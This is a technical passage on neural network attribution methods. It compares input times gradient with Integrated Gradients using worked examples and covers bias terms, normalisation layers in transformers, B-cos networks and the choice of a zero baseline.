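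For a photograph and a black baseline, a segment without kinks would mean that no neuron switches while the picture brightens from black, which is unlikely in a large network. How much the crossings matter in practice has to be measured, and Hesse and colleagues measured the differences between the two methods on trained image classifiers.

The formula also accounts for the standard saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where input times gradient attributes 0 to x. The derivative drops from 1 to 0 halfway along the path, so input times gradient minus Integrated Gradients is 2 × ½ × (−1) = −1, and Integrated Gradients attributes 1 to x. Input times gradient misses a contribution in this example, but it can also attribute more than Integrated Gradients does. At (3, 1) in the two-neuron network, it attributes 3 to x₁, while Integrated Gradients attributes 0.

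### The bias term

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* shows exactly what input times gradient leaves out. Its proof turns the biases into inputs. Multiply each bias by an extra input that always equals 1, and the result is a network without biases but with more inputs, to which Euler's theorem applies:

F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂ᵢF(x) + Σₙ bₙ × ∂F/∂bₙ.

The second sum, over all the biases in the network, is the bias term. In the saturation example at x = 2, the constant 1 in front of the ReLU receives a credit of 1, and the bias inside the ReLU receives 0 because that neuron is off. The paper argues that these bias credits belong in the explanation and builds heat maps from the credits of neurons as well as pixels.

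*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) restates the identity without using derivatives with respect to biases. At almost any input, the bias term is the constant in the network's local formula, so it equals the output minus the sum of the input-times-gradient credits. Armenta puts the credits and the constant in a matrix with one row per class, and each row sums to that class's logit. The offsets of batch normalisation layers also count as biases here.

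The completeness gap follows by substitution. The credits add up to F(x) minus the bias term, and the change in output is F(x) − F(0), so

completeness gap = F(0) − bias term.

At (3, 1) in the two-neuron network, the bias term is −2 and F(0) is 0, so the gap is 2. In the saturation example, the bias term is 1 and the gap is −1. The bias term is constant wherever the same linear formula applies, so the gap is too. In the table, the gap jumps from 0 to 2 at the line x₁ − x₂ = 1 and stays at 2 beyond it.

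The bias term can be large in trained networks. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, fed a photograph of a gazelle to an ordinary ResNet-50 and added up activation times gradient at successive layers, starting with the input. Without biases, every layer's sum would equal the logit, which was 18.3. The actual sums were very different, and many were negative. In a version retrained without biases, every layer's sum equalled the new logit of 20.2.

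The credits at the input can be correct even when the sums in hidden layers are negative. For inputs between 0 and 1, the saturation function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals x, and input times gradient correctly gives x. But at the hidden neuron, the activation is 1 − x and the gradient is −1, so their product is negative. Biases let a network invert a signal in this way, and Grabska-Barwińska suspects that this explains the changes of sign in ResNet-50.

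The same study set the biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers without retraining them. This ruined most of the networks with batch normalisation. Among those without it, only CaffeNet lost more than one percentage point of accuracy, and VGG-16 was almost unaffected. This suggests that VGG-16's bias terms are small, although accuracy is only an indirect measure of their size, because an offset that shifts all the logits equally doesn't change the predicted class. Removing the biases from ResNet-50 made its signed heat maps more accurate in Grabska-Barwińska's tests, but the maps of absolute values hardly improved.

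### The completeness gap as a check

Anyone who computes input times gradient already has the output and the gradient at the input. The gap requires only one more number, F(0), from a forward pass on the all-zero input, and this can be reused for every input. Checking 10,000 images for one class therefore adds a single forward pass in total.

A gap other than zero proves that at least one credit differs from its Integrated Gradients counterpart, since the latter always add up correctly. The absolute differences must add up to at least the size of the gap. But a zero gap does not prove agreement. Consider

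F = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1),

which equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are larger. At (1.5, 1.5) the output is 6. Input times gradient gives 4.5 and 1.5, which also add up to 6, so the gap is zero. Integrated Gradients gives 2.5 and 3.5. The two methods therefore rank the features in opposite orders, and the check finds nothing. Both kinks lie two thirds of the way along the path, where one raises the first derivative by 2 and the other lowers the second by 2. The errors of 2 and −2 cancel in the sum.

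Repeating the check at scaled copies of this input would not help. Along the diagonal, the output is always four times the features' common value, so the gap is zero at every point of the path. The gap depends only on how the output changes when all the features grow together, which does not determine how the methods divide the output among the features.

The function is a continuous version of an example that *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* uses against Integrated Gradients. The formula 3x₁ + x₂ applies at (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4), so the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three points. Yet Integrated Gradients ranks x₂ first at (1.5, 1.5), gives both features 4 at (2, 2), and ranks x₁ first at (4, 4), with 10 against 6. The paper calls this counterintuitive. It also proves that no map with one number per feature can, in general,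 both account for the output and depend only on the linear piece that contains the input. Each piece has one coefficient per feature plus a constant, so the map has one number too few to represent it. This conflict doesn't arise in networks without biases or for inputs on the same linear piece as the baseline. Elsewhere, disagreement between the two methods shows that input times gradient approximates Integrated Gradients poorly, but not which method describes the network better.

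The check can also raise a false alarm at an input that lies exactly on a kink. Armenta gives the example of ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1, which equals x everywhere, so the credit at x = 1 should be 1. But both ReLUs have an input of zero at that point, and software that sets the ReLU's derivative to 0 there returns a gradient of 0. The credit is then 0 and the gap is −1.

### Curved activations

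With a curved activation function, the gradient changes continuously, so the two methods can disagree even if the network has no biases. For a single tanh neuron, F = tanh(x), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x, which equals x times the average slope, tanh(x)/x. Input times gradient multiplies x by the slope at x instead. Armenta compares the two slopes at x = 0.105, where they are close, at 0.9963 and 0.9891. Farther from zero, the curve flattens and the two attributions differ more. At x = 2, Integrated Gradients gives 0.96 and input times gradient gives 0.14.

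The sigmoid behaves similarly, except that its output at x = 0 is 0.5 instead of 0. At x = 4 its output is 0.98, so Integrated Gradients attributes the rise of 0.48 to x, while input times gradient attributes only 0.07.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* extends the bias term to curved activation functions by adding an implicit bias for each neuron. If a neuron applies f to the weighted sum z, its implicit bias is f(z) − f′(z)z, which is where the tangent to f at z crosses the vertical axis. The formula for the completeness gap still holds. The output minus the total credits already includes the implicit biases, so the user doesn't need to compute them one by one.

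GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. For a single GELU neuron, the gap between the two methods is z² times the standard normal density at z. The gap peaks at about 0.29 near z = 1.4 and falls to 0.002 by z = 4. A GELU neuron therefore differs from a ReLU mainly near zero, whereas a tanh neuron differs more as z grows.

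### Input times gradient as a one-step sum

*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* describes input times gradient as Integrated Gradients with one step. This description depends on where the sum takes its gradients. With one step, the sum that Sundararajan and colleagues use takes the gradient at the input, whereas a midpoint rule would take it halfway between the baseline and the input. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 1.5, the gradient at the input gives a credit of 0, the gradient at the midpoint gives 1.5, and the integral gives 1.

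The statement is therefore about a numerical approximation, and the axioms that hold for the integral don't carry over to it. The difference formula is exactly the error of the one-step sum. With m steps, a kink's contribution to the error shrinks from αₖ times the jump to at most 1/m times the jump. In the saturation example at x = 2, where the correct value is 1, the sum gives 0 with one step, 0.8 with 10, 0.96 with 50 and 0.993 with 300. The toy model in the 2026 paper is linear and has no biases, so one step is exact for it.

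### When a small gap can be guaranteed

Some networks with biases come close enough to scaling with their input that the gap cannot grow without limit. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, define near-homogeneity by allowing a limited error in Euler's theorem. For degree one in the input, their definition requires

|Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂ᵢF(x) − F(x)| ≤ C,

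where C may depend on the weights and biases but not on x. The gap is the expression between the bars plus F(0), so its size is at most C + |F(0)|.

Cai and colleagues list many common layers that satisfy this condition: fully connected layers with biases followed by a ReLU, leaky ReLU, GELU, softplus or SiLU, as well as convolution, pooling and skip connections. They show that the degree of a chain of layers is the product of the layers' degrees, so a chain of degree-one layers has degree one. This covers VGG, as well as ResNet and DenseNet without batch normalisation. Their definition excludes normalisation layers and softmax. SwiGLU, an activation that multiplies two weighted sums together, has degree two, so the gap grows with the output.

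For a ReLU network, the gap is bounded because the network has finitely many linear pieces and the gap is constant on each. When one layer feeds another, the error in Euler's theorem for the pair is the outer layer's own error plus the inner layer's error multiplied by the outer layer's slope. Errors from early layers are therefore multiplied by the slopes of all the later ones, so the bound C can be much larger than the logits in a deep network.

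A bounded gap is relatively small only if the output is much larger. A tanh neuron has a gap no larger than 1, but its output never exceeds 1 either. In the two-neuron network, the two methods' credits differ by 3 and −1 from (3, 1) to (30, 10), while most of the credits grow about tenfold. If the weights and inputs both grow, each layer approaches the same layer without its bias, and GELU approaches the ReLU, so the limit is an X-DNN. Pixel values have a maximum, however, so the inputs from a real image can't grow indefinitely. Larger weights alone don't help. Multiplying every weight and bias in the two-neuron network by 10 multiplies both its output and its gap by 100.

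Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, use a version of approximate homogeneity that suits bounded inputs better. They call a function ε-approximately homogeneous if the error in Euler's theorem is at most ε throughout a chosen region, such as the range of valid pixel values. If a whole network had this property with degree one, and its output were zero at the zero input, its gap would be at most ε for every image in the region. Wang and colleagues assume the property for individual blocks of a network to study how well it generalises, so their theory doesn't provide an ε for a trained classifier.

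Both definitions limit the sum of the differences, not the difference for any one feature. In the two-neuron network the gap is never more than 2. But wherever x₁ − x₂ = 2 and both features are positive, input times gradient gives x₁ a credit equal to its value, while Integrated Gradients gives it zero. At (101, 99) these credits are 101 and 0, although the gap is less than 1 per cent of the output. Bounding the error in a single credit requires knowing how the gradient changes between zero and the input, which cannot be determined from a single backward pass at the input.

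## Normalisation layers and transformers

Many current language models are transformers with no biases in their linear layers, but they are still not X-DNNs. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or patches of an image) and mixes information between them. It contains normalisation layers, which divide a vector by a measure of its size. If we ignore a small constant in the denominator, such a layer has degree zero, and the proof that Integrated Gradients equals input times gradient divided by the degree k doesn't work when k is zero.

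### Layers of degree zero

RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), divides each feature by the root mean square of them all:

yᵢ = gᵢ × xᵢ / √(mean(x²) + e).

Here mean(x²) is the average of the squared features, gᵢ is a learned scale, and e is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, set e to 0.00001 in their experiments. LayerNorm, an older design, subtracts the mean of the features, then divides by their standard deviation (again with e under the root), and usually adds a learned bias.

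Without e, doubling the input doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the output stays the same. LayerNorm has the same property. Batch normalisation does not, because after training it usually divides by a stored, constant variance and so acts as a linear layer with a bias.

For degree zero, Euler's theorem says that

Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂ᵢF(x) = 0 × F(x) = 0.

The input-times-gradient credits therefore sum to zero, however large the output is. This holds for any F that depends on x only through the normalised vector. Zhang and colleagues state it geometrically, as the gradient being at right angles to the input. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, prove it for the last hidden vector of a language model, which passes through a final normalisation layer before the model computes its logits.

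The constant e leaves a small remainder. Suppose F is a weighted sum of RMSNorm's outputs, and write N for the numerator, which is a weighted sum of the features. Scaling the input by a gives

F(ax) = aN / √(a² mean(x²) + e).

Differentiating with respect to a and setting a = 1 gives the total of the credits:

Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂ᵢF(x) = F(x) × e / (mean(x²) + e).

### An example with two features

For F = x₁ / √(mean(x²) + e) at the input (3, 1), the mean square is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so F is 3/√5, or about 1.34, when e is negligible. The gradient is about (0.045, −0.134), so input times gradient gives credits of about 0.13 and −0.13. Because F is zero at the zero baseline, completeness requires the credits to sum to 1.34. They sum to about zero, so the gap is as large as the output.

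| Method | e | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.00001 | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.000003 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 0.00001 | 0.61 | −0.60 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients, 300 steps | 0.00001 | 1.04 | −0.81 | 0.23 |
| Integrated Gradients, exact | 0.00001 | 2.18 | −0.84 | 1.34 |
| Integrated Gradients, exact | 0.000001 | 2.34 | −0.99 | 1.34 |

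The sums with 50 and 300 steps fail because nearly all of the change in the output happens while the scaled input is close to zero. There e dominates the denominator, and RMSNorm acts as a linear map with slope 1/√e, as *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) notes in an analysis of training. For e = 0.00001 this slope is 316. The output rises steeply until the mean square of the scaled input is well above e, and then levels off. More than half of the total change occurs in the first thousandth of the path. A 50-step sum takes its first gradient at α = 0.02, where the output is already above 99 per cent of its final value.

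About 7,000 evenly spaced steps, rather than the usual 20 to 300, would bring the total within 5 per cent. For any fixed number of steps, the total approaches zero as e does. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves the same limit for LayerNorm.

The exact credits depend on e, which an engineer chose to avoid division by zero, not for attribution. Each tenfold reduction in e adds about 0.15 to the credit of x₁ and subtracts the same amount from that of x₂, without limit, even though changing e from 0.00001 to 0.000001 alters the output at (3, 1) by only about one part in a million. The credits change this much because they depend on the steep stretch near zero. For this layer, input times gradient misses the total entirely, while Integrated Gradients gets the total right but divides it in a way that depends on an arbitrary constant.

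A real network has this steep stretch only if the vector entering the normalisation layer shrinks to zero along the path. In a language model without biases or added position vectors, the embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) shrink to zero. In a vision transformer that adds a position vector to each patch, the position vector remains even when the image is black, so the start of the path is usually less steep.

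### Why skip connections leave no single degree

If a transformer only passed its embeddings through a normalisation layer and then through further layers, the whole network would have degree zero. But most also have skip connections around the normalised branches. In the common "pre-norm" design, which Kanavalau and colleagues study, each block updates the token vectors H in two stages:

H′ = H + Attention(Norm(H)),

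H″ = H′ + MLP(Norm(H′)).

Attention mixes the tokens, and the MLP is a small feedforward network that processes each token separately. Ignoring e, multiplying H by a leaves Attention(Norm(H)) unchanged, and the skip connection passes on aH. Their sum has a term of degree one and a term of degree zero, so it is not homogeneous of any degree.

Adding a skip connection to the two-feature example shows this. Let G = x₁ + F. The output is 4.34 at (3, 1) and 7.34 at (6, 2), where a function of degree one would give 8.68 and one of degree zero would give 4.34. Input times gradient gives credits of 3.13 and −0.13 at (3, 1), which add up to 3, the contribution of the skip connection alone. Integrated Gradients with e = 0.00001 gives 5.18 and −0.84.

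The final normalisation layer doesn't restore a common degree. It makes the credits at the last hidden vector sum to zero, but scaling the embeddings changes the balance between the skip connections and the branches, which changes the direction of that vector and can change the output. The two methods agree exactly at every input only if the output has degree one (up to a constant), so they must disagree somewhere on such a network, even if it has no biases.

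This also weakens Sundararajan and colleagues' argument for using an all-zero baseline for text, which is that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. In a pre-norm transformer, halving an embedding leaves the input to the first attention layer almost unchanged, and the embedding's size matters only through the skip connection.

Kanavalau and colleagues trained small language models, with 1 to 30 million parameters, whose normalisation layers gradually turned into fixed linear maps. Replacing all but the final normalisation layer raised the validation loss by about 0.7 to 1.5 per cent, and replacing all of them raised it by about 0.8 to 1.8 per cent. But these models still contain attention, which computes each score by multiplying a vector from one token by a vector from another. Without normalisation, doubling the embeddings therefore quadruples the scores in the first layer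 and shifts weight towards the highest-scoring tokens. The models' MLPs also use SwiGLU, which has degree two.

### Holding terms constant

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identified which layers prevent the credits from adding up to the network's output. They multiplied activations by gradients at the input and the output of each layer and compared the two sums. If the sums match at every layer, a property they call conservation, the credits at the network's input add up to its output.

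For LayerNorm without its learned scale and bias, they found that

sum at input = sum at output × (1 − Var(x) / (Var(x) + e)).

With a variance of 1 and e = 0.00001, only about a thousandth of 1 per cent of the sum survives.

An attention head computes each output as a weighted average of token vectors, yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ. A softmax turns the scores qᵢⱼ into the weights pᵢⱼ, and each score compares token i with a token x′ⱼ, which may come from the same sequence. If the scores and the token vectors both average zero under the weights, the conservation equation is

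sum at input = sum at output + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂F/∂yⱼ.

The covariance term appears because changing a token changes the attention weights as well as the vectors being averaged. It appears twice because each score is a product of two token vectors, and input times gradient counts the effect once for each. The term is unlikely to vanish, since the scores depend on the tokens.

One remedy is to treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's denominator as constants during the backward pass. Calling "detach" on them does this without changing the forward pass. The attention head then becomes a fixed weighted sum, and LayerNorm subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number. Both operations are linear, so input times gradient on the modified network conserves the sum of the attributions.

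Ali and colleagues tested this on models of text, handwritten digits and molecules. The new totals followed the models' outputs closely, with small discrepancies that they attribute to biases. On the digit model, the totals from plain input times gradient were almost anticorrelated with the output. In a second test, they started from empty inputs, added the tokens or graph nodes with the most credit first, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. Detaching improved this score on all nine datasets. On film-review sentences, the score increased from 0.847 to 0.908. Holding only LayerNorm's denominator constant gave 0.907 and holding only the attention weights constant gave 0.855, so LayerNorm accounted for nearly all the improvement. They did not include Integrated Gradients in this comparison.

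In the two-feature example, detaching fixes the denominator at √5, so the gradient becomes (0.447, 0) and the credits become 1.34 and 0. These now sum to the correct total, but Integrated Gradients gives 2.18 and −0.84. x₂ affects the output only through the denominator, so detaching gives it zero credit, even though setting x₂ to zero would raise F from 1.34 to 1.41.

A formula from Zhang and colleagues shows that, for a single vector, detaching adds a multiple of that vector to the true gradient, here 0.134 × (3, 1). Multiplying by the input adds 1.21 to the credit of x₁ and 0.13 to that of x₂. Detaching therefore distributes the missing output of 1.34 in proportion to the squares of the features, 9 to 1.

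The detached gradient is not the gradient of the function the network computes. Zhang and colleagues trained a six-layer language model with detached denominators in the layers that normalise attention queries. Its test loss was 0.060 nats per token higher than that of a model trained with true gradients, although detaching does not change the forward pass.

Later methods have kept the remedy and extended it. Mehri and colleagues also hold the gates of activations such as GELU constant. They halve the gradients to both branches when two branches are multiplied, as in SwiGLU, which is the same as dividing by k for a function of degree two. On a vision transformer, these changes raised input times gradient's average score in a deletion test only from 37.0 to 38.1 (higher is better), and its score on X-ray images fell from 25.5 to 21.6. The changes raised the average for FullGrad+, which also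 adds up credits from hidden layers and biases, from 48.1 to 62.8. Integrated Gradients scored 36.6 with a 50-step sum, which may be far from the exact integral in a network with LayerNorm.

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for preferring the detached gradient that is unrelated to attribution totals. It treats a layer of a vision transformer as a matrix L(X) applied to the input X, plus a bias. The layer's derivative is the sum of L(X) and a term for how L changes with X. *DAVE* drops the second term because it can make attributions unstable under tiny changes to the image. It then averages what remains over small rotations, shifts and noise, so the method needs more than one pass.

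Which terms to hold constant depends on what is being explained. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains a vision transformer's output given its attention weights, so it detaches them. Explaining why the network attended to one patch rather than another would require passing credit through the weights, as the rival method AttnLRP does.

### The detached Jacobian

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) applies the same idea to whole language models. The Jacobian of a network is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a model's predicted output vector, it consists of one matrix per input token. If the network had degree one, multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results would reproduce the output exactly. For Qwen 3 14B, the sum computed with the ordinary Jacobian is far from the output.

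Golden therefore detaches the denominators of the normalisation layers, the attention weights and the nonlinear factors in the activations. For example, the Swish activation is x × sigmoid(βx), and detaching the sigmoid leaves x times a constant. With these terms fixed, each operation is a matrix applied to its input, and the matrices combine into one per token:

y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺ xᵢ,

where xᵢ is now the whole embedding of token i and Jᵢ⁺ is its detached Jacobian.

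Golden demonstrated this on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and on versions of DeepSeek R1, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2. In double precision, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³. Computing the full matrices for eight tokens took about 10 seconds with Llama 3.2 3B. Computing credits for a single logit would need only one backward pass through the detached network.

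The matrices are valid only at the exact input for which Golden computed them. Unlike the gradient of a ReLU network, they change as soon as the embeddings do, so they cannot be used to predict how the output would respond to even a small change in the embeddings. They also vary along the path from zero, where the gradient of an X-DNN stays constant.

An error of 10⁻¹³ confirms that the code implements an algebraic identity, but it is little evidence that the credits are right, because a nonlinear function can usually be written as a matrix times its input in many ways. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), Integrated Gradients gives 3 and 3, while holding x₂ constant gives 6 and 0 and holding x₁ constant gives 0 and 6. All three pairs add up to the output, 6. In a model without biases, zero embeddings produce a zero output, so the detached credits satisfy completeness with a zero baseline, but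 they can still differ from Integrated Gradients for every token.

Golden has separate evidence that the matrices capture concepts. He computed one from the phrase "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer and used it to alter the model's activations on unrelated prompts. Given the start of a sentence about a painting, Qwen 3 8B then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. This pilot used one example for each of three models and did not test how the matrices divide credit among tokens.

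### B-cos networks

In B-cos networks, a frozen matrix of this kind is part of the design. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace a neuron's weighted sum with

(ŵ · x) × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹,

where ŵ is the weight vector rescaled to length one, cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights, and B is a number fixed before training. The output can be no larger than the length of x, and it reaches this maximum only if x points in the same direction as w. Training the network to produce high scores for the correct class therefore pulls the weights towards patterns in the images.

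Böhle and colleagues explain a logit by treating the cosine factors as constants and combining the layers into a single matrix W(x). They then multiply the row for the chosen class by the input, feature by feature, to get each feature's credit. They remove the biases, including those in normalisation layers, so that the credits add up to the logit. In their vision transformers, the credits for the image still leave out the contribution of the added position vectors.

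Their best models exceed 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 92.4 per cent but made the explanations better at locating the right image in a grid of several.

A single unit with B = 2 and w = (1, 0) is enough to separate this explanation from Integrated Gradients. For positive x₁, its output is

F = x₁² / √(x₁² + x₂²).

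At (3, 1) the cosine is 3/√10, or about 0.95, and the output is 2.85.

| Attribution | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in explanation, cosine held constant | 2.85 | 0 | 2.85 |
| Input times gradient, true gradient | 3.13 | −0.28 | 2.85 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 3.13 | −0.28 | 2.85 |

Scaling the input doesn't change its angle to the weights, so the unit is homogeneous of degree one and the last two rows agree exactly. The built-in explanation sums to the same total but assigns zero to x₂, even though x₂ turns the input away from w and lowers the output from 3 to 2.85.

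The unit is itself an X-DNN, and so is any network built only from such units. For these networks, one ordinary backward pass is enough to compute the Integrated Gradients attributions, while the built-in explanation generally gives different ones. Batch normalisation preserves the degree of homogeneity if it uses a stored variance and has no biases or stored mean. LayerNorm does not preserve it, because it computes its denominator from the input.

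In these networks, the all-zero baseline also does not correspond to any image, not even a black one. Böhle and colleagues encode each pixel with six numbers: its red, green and blue values and one minus each of them. A value and its complement cannot both be zero.

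## What the zero baseline assumes

The formula for X-Gradient contains no baseline, but its credits always measure change from the all-zero input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods whose credits add up to a total, points out that every such method compares the prediction with a reference point, explicitly or implicitly. Users can choose a different reference with Integrated Gradients but not with X-Gradient, because removing the biases fixes the reference at zero.

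### Why the shortcut starts at zero

Multiplying the input of a bias-free network by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along every ray from zero. The output at zero is also zero, so the attributions sum to the whole output. A straight path from any other baseline usually crosses these rays, and the gradient can change abruptly along it.

The neuron F = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs 2 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 2). A fraction α of the way along the straight path from the baseline to the input, the point is (3α, 2 − α) and x₁ − x₂ is 4α − 2, so the neuron is off for the first half of the path and on for the second. The average gradient is therefore (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying it by the changes in the features, 3 and −1, gives Integrated Gradients credits of 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to the output change of 2. The shortcut of multiplying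 the changes by the gradient at the input, (1, −1), gives credits of 3 and 1, which add up to 4, twice the true change.

With a baseline of zero, both methods give credits of 3 and −1. The credit for x₂ is negative because x₂ rises from 0 to 1, which lowers the output. With a baseline of (0, 2), the credit for x₂ is positive, which is also correct for that baseline, because x₂ falls from 2 to 1, which raises the output.

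The shortcut does work from a non-zero baseline if the same neurons are on at the baseline and the input. From (1, 0), for example, the changes are 2 and 1, and the credits of 2 and −1 correctly add up to 1. But a blank picture is unlikely to activate exactly the same neurons as a photograph.

For the shortcut to work from a fixed baseline x′ at every input, F − F(x′) would have to scale from x′, just as F scales from zero. The two scaling rules together imply

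F(x + t x′) = F(x) + t F(x′) for every number t,

so the network would have to be linear in the direction of x′. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has this property for x′ = (1, 1), because adding the same number to both features changes nothing. An image classifier would have it for a grey baseline if brightening every pixel equally changed the logit at a constant rate, but removing the biases doesn't ensure this.

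### What zero stands for

The meaning of an all-zero input depends on the encoding of the data.

| Data | Meaning of zero |
|---|---|
| Pixels from 0 to 1 | black |
| Pixels from −1 to 1 | mid-grey |
| Pixels after subtracting the average colour | the average colour |
| Measurements after subtracting their average | an average value |
| One-hot categories (1 if the category applies, otherwise 0) | no category applies |
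| Word embeddings | a vector that need not belong to any word |

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) gives the usual constants for normalising ImageNet photographs. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the classifier subtracts 0.485 from red, 0.456 from green and 0.406 from blue, then divides by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. After normalisation, zero is a brownish grey and black is (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80). Anyone who passes a normalised image to Captum and keeps the default baseline is computing attributions relative to that grey. When Hesse and colleagues tested low-contrast images, they multiplied normalised images by factors such as 0.3, which fades a picture towards the same grey rather than darkening it to black.

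The encoding can also give two methods different baselines in the same experiment. Kavak and Wachinger apply all their methods to pixels between −1 and 1. They start Integrated Gradients from black, which is −1, but input times gradient multiplies by the pixel value, so its baseline is 0, which is mid-grey. Any difference between the two sets of credits is then partly due to the different baselines.

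In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with pixels from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. The outputs and gradients stayed the same, but input times gradient and Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline both produced different heat maps. White is zero after the shift, so the white strokes of the digit get almost no credit. Integrated Gradients from a black baseline gave the same map before and after, because that baseline moved with the data, from 0 to −1.

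They then designed a shift to produce a picture of their choice. To make input times gradient draw a picture s, one solves

(xᵢ + mᵢ) × ∂ᵢF(x) = sᵢ

for the shift m. They used a hand-drawn cat for s and limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the explanation of the digit, including with Integrated Gradients from zero and from black.

Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method should be unaffected by such shifts. Integrated Gradients is unaffected if the user shifts the baseline by the same m as the data, because the differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ and the gradients then stay the same. X-Gradient has no baseline to shift.

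Their construction relies on first-layer biases, which an X-DNN lacks, but some input shifts leave the output unchanged even without a bias. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the temperatures inside and outside a building, and a network computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At 3 and 1 degrees Celsius, X-Gradient gives credits of 3 and −1. In kelvins, the same temperatures are 276.15 and 274.15, and the credits are 276.15 and −274.15. In both cases the output is 2 and the credits exactly match Integrated Gradients from zero. The credits differ between the two units because the zero baseline is the freezing point of water in Celsius and absolute zero in kelvins.

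One-hot data has a different problem, since nobody in the data is all zeros. Consider two bias-free linear models of a health score:

A = −2 × smoker + man + woman

B = non-smoker − smoker.

If every record marks exactly one of "man" and "woman" and exactly one of "smoker" and "non-smoker", both models give −1 to smokers and 1 to non-smokers. They differ only on inputs that cannot occur, such as a record that marks a smoking status but no sex. Yet for a man who doesn't smoke, X-Gradient gives the whole credit of 1 to "man" on model A and to "non-smoker" on model B. With a real person as the baseline, such as a woman who smokes, the entire difference of 2 is credited to smoking in both models, once the credits for each attribute's columns are added together.

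An all-zero embedding is one of several common baselines for text models. The Alan Turing Institute's *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP* lists it alongside padding tokens and neutral text. The zero vector's position among the word vectors is arbitrary, because adding the same vector to every embedding and adjusting the next layer's bias to compensate would not change a simple network's predictions.

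Zero is easier to interpret for some signals. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, zero means no signal at all, but the study also ran Integrated Gradients from random noise with the mean and variance of the training recordings to see how far the explanations depended on the baseline. Weather and climate research has no obvious "null" state. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) suggests using the average conditions for the day of the year, a reference forecast or another run of the same forecast, depending on the purpose of the explanation. It warns that an average state may never occur.

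### Features whose value is zero

At (3, 0), ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs 3. X-Gradient attributes 3 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, because it multiplies x₂'s gradient of −1 by its value of 0. Yet the output depends on x₂ being low, since raising x₂ to 3 would reduce the output to 0.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, imagine a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a blood sugar of zero, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline attributes none of the high predicted risk to blood sugar, even though that value would be fatal. They found the same effect in photographs, where the black parts of a killer whale received no attribution with a black baseline. Kavak and Wachinger call this "baseline blindness".

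Any baseline image of one constant colour has such a blind spot. Sturmfels and colleagues note that this is part of what a baseline means, since a feature treated as missing should get no credit for the prediction. But black can be empty background in one part of a photograph and part of a whale in another. Normalising the image moves the blind spot to the average colour, so black pixels can get credit while a grey object close to that colour gets very little.

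Hesse and colleagues list the zero baseline among the limitations of their method, warning that it generally gives lower scores to features near zero, which can be misleading, and that other baselines may suit some tasks better. The effect is systematic on one-hot data. If a column is 1 for patients with a fever and 0 for everyone else, the absence of a fever always gets zero attribution, no matter how much it lowers the predicted risk. Adding a "no fever" column allows it to receive a nonzero attribution.

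### The case for zero

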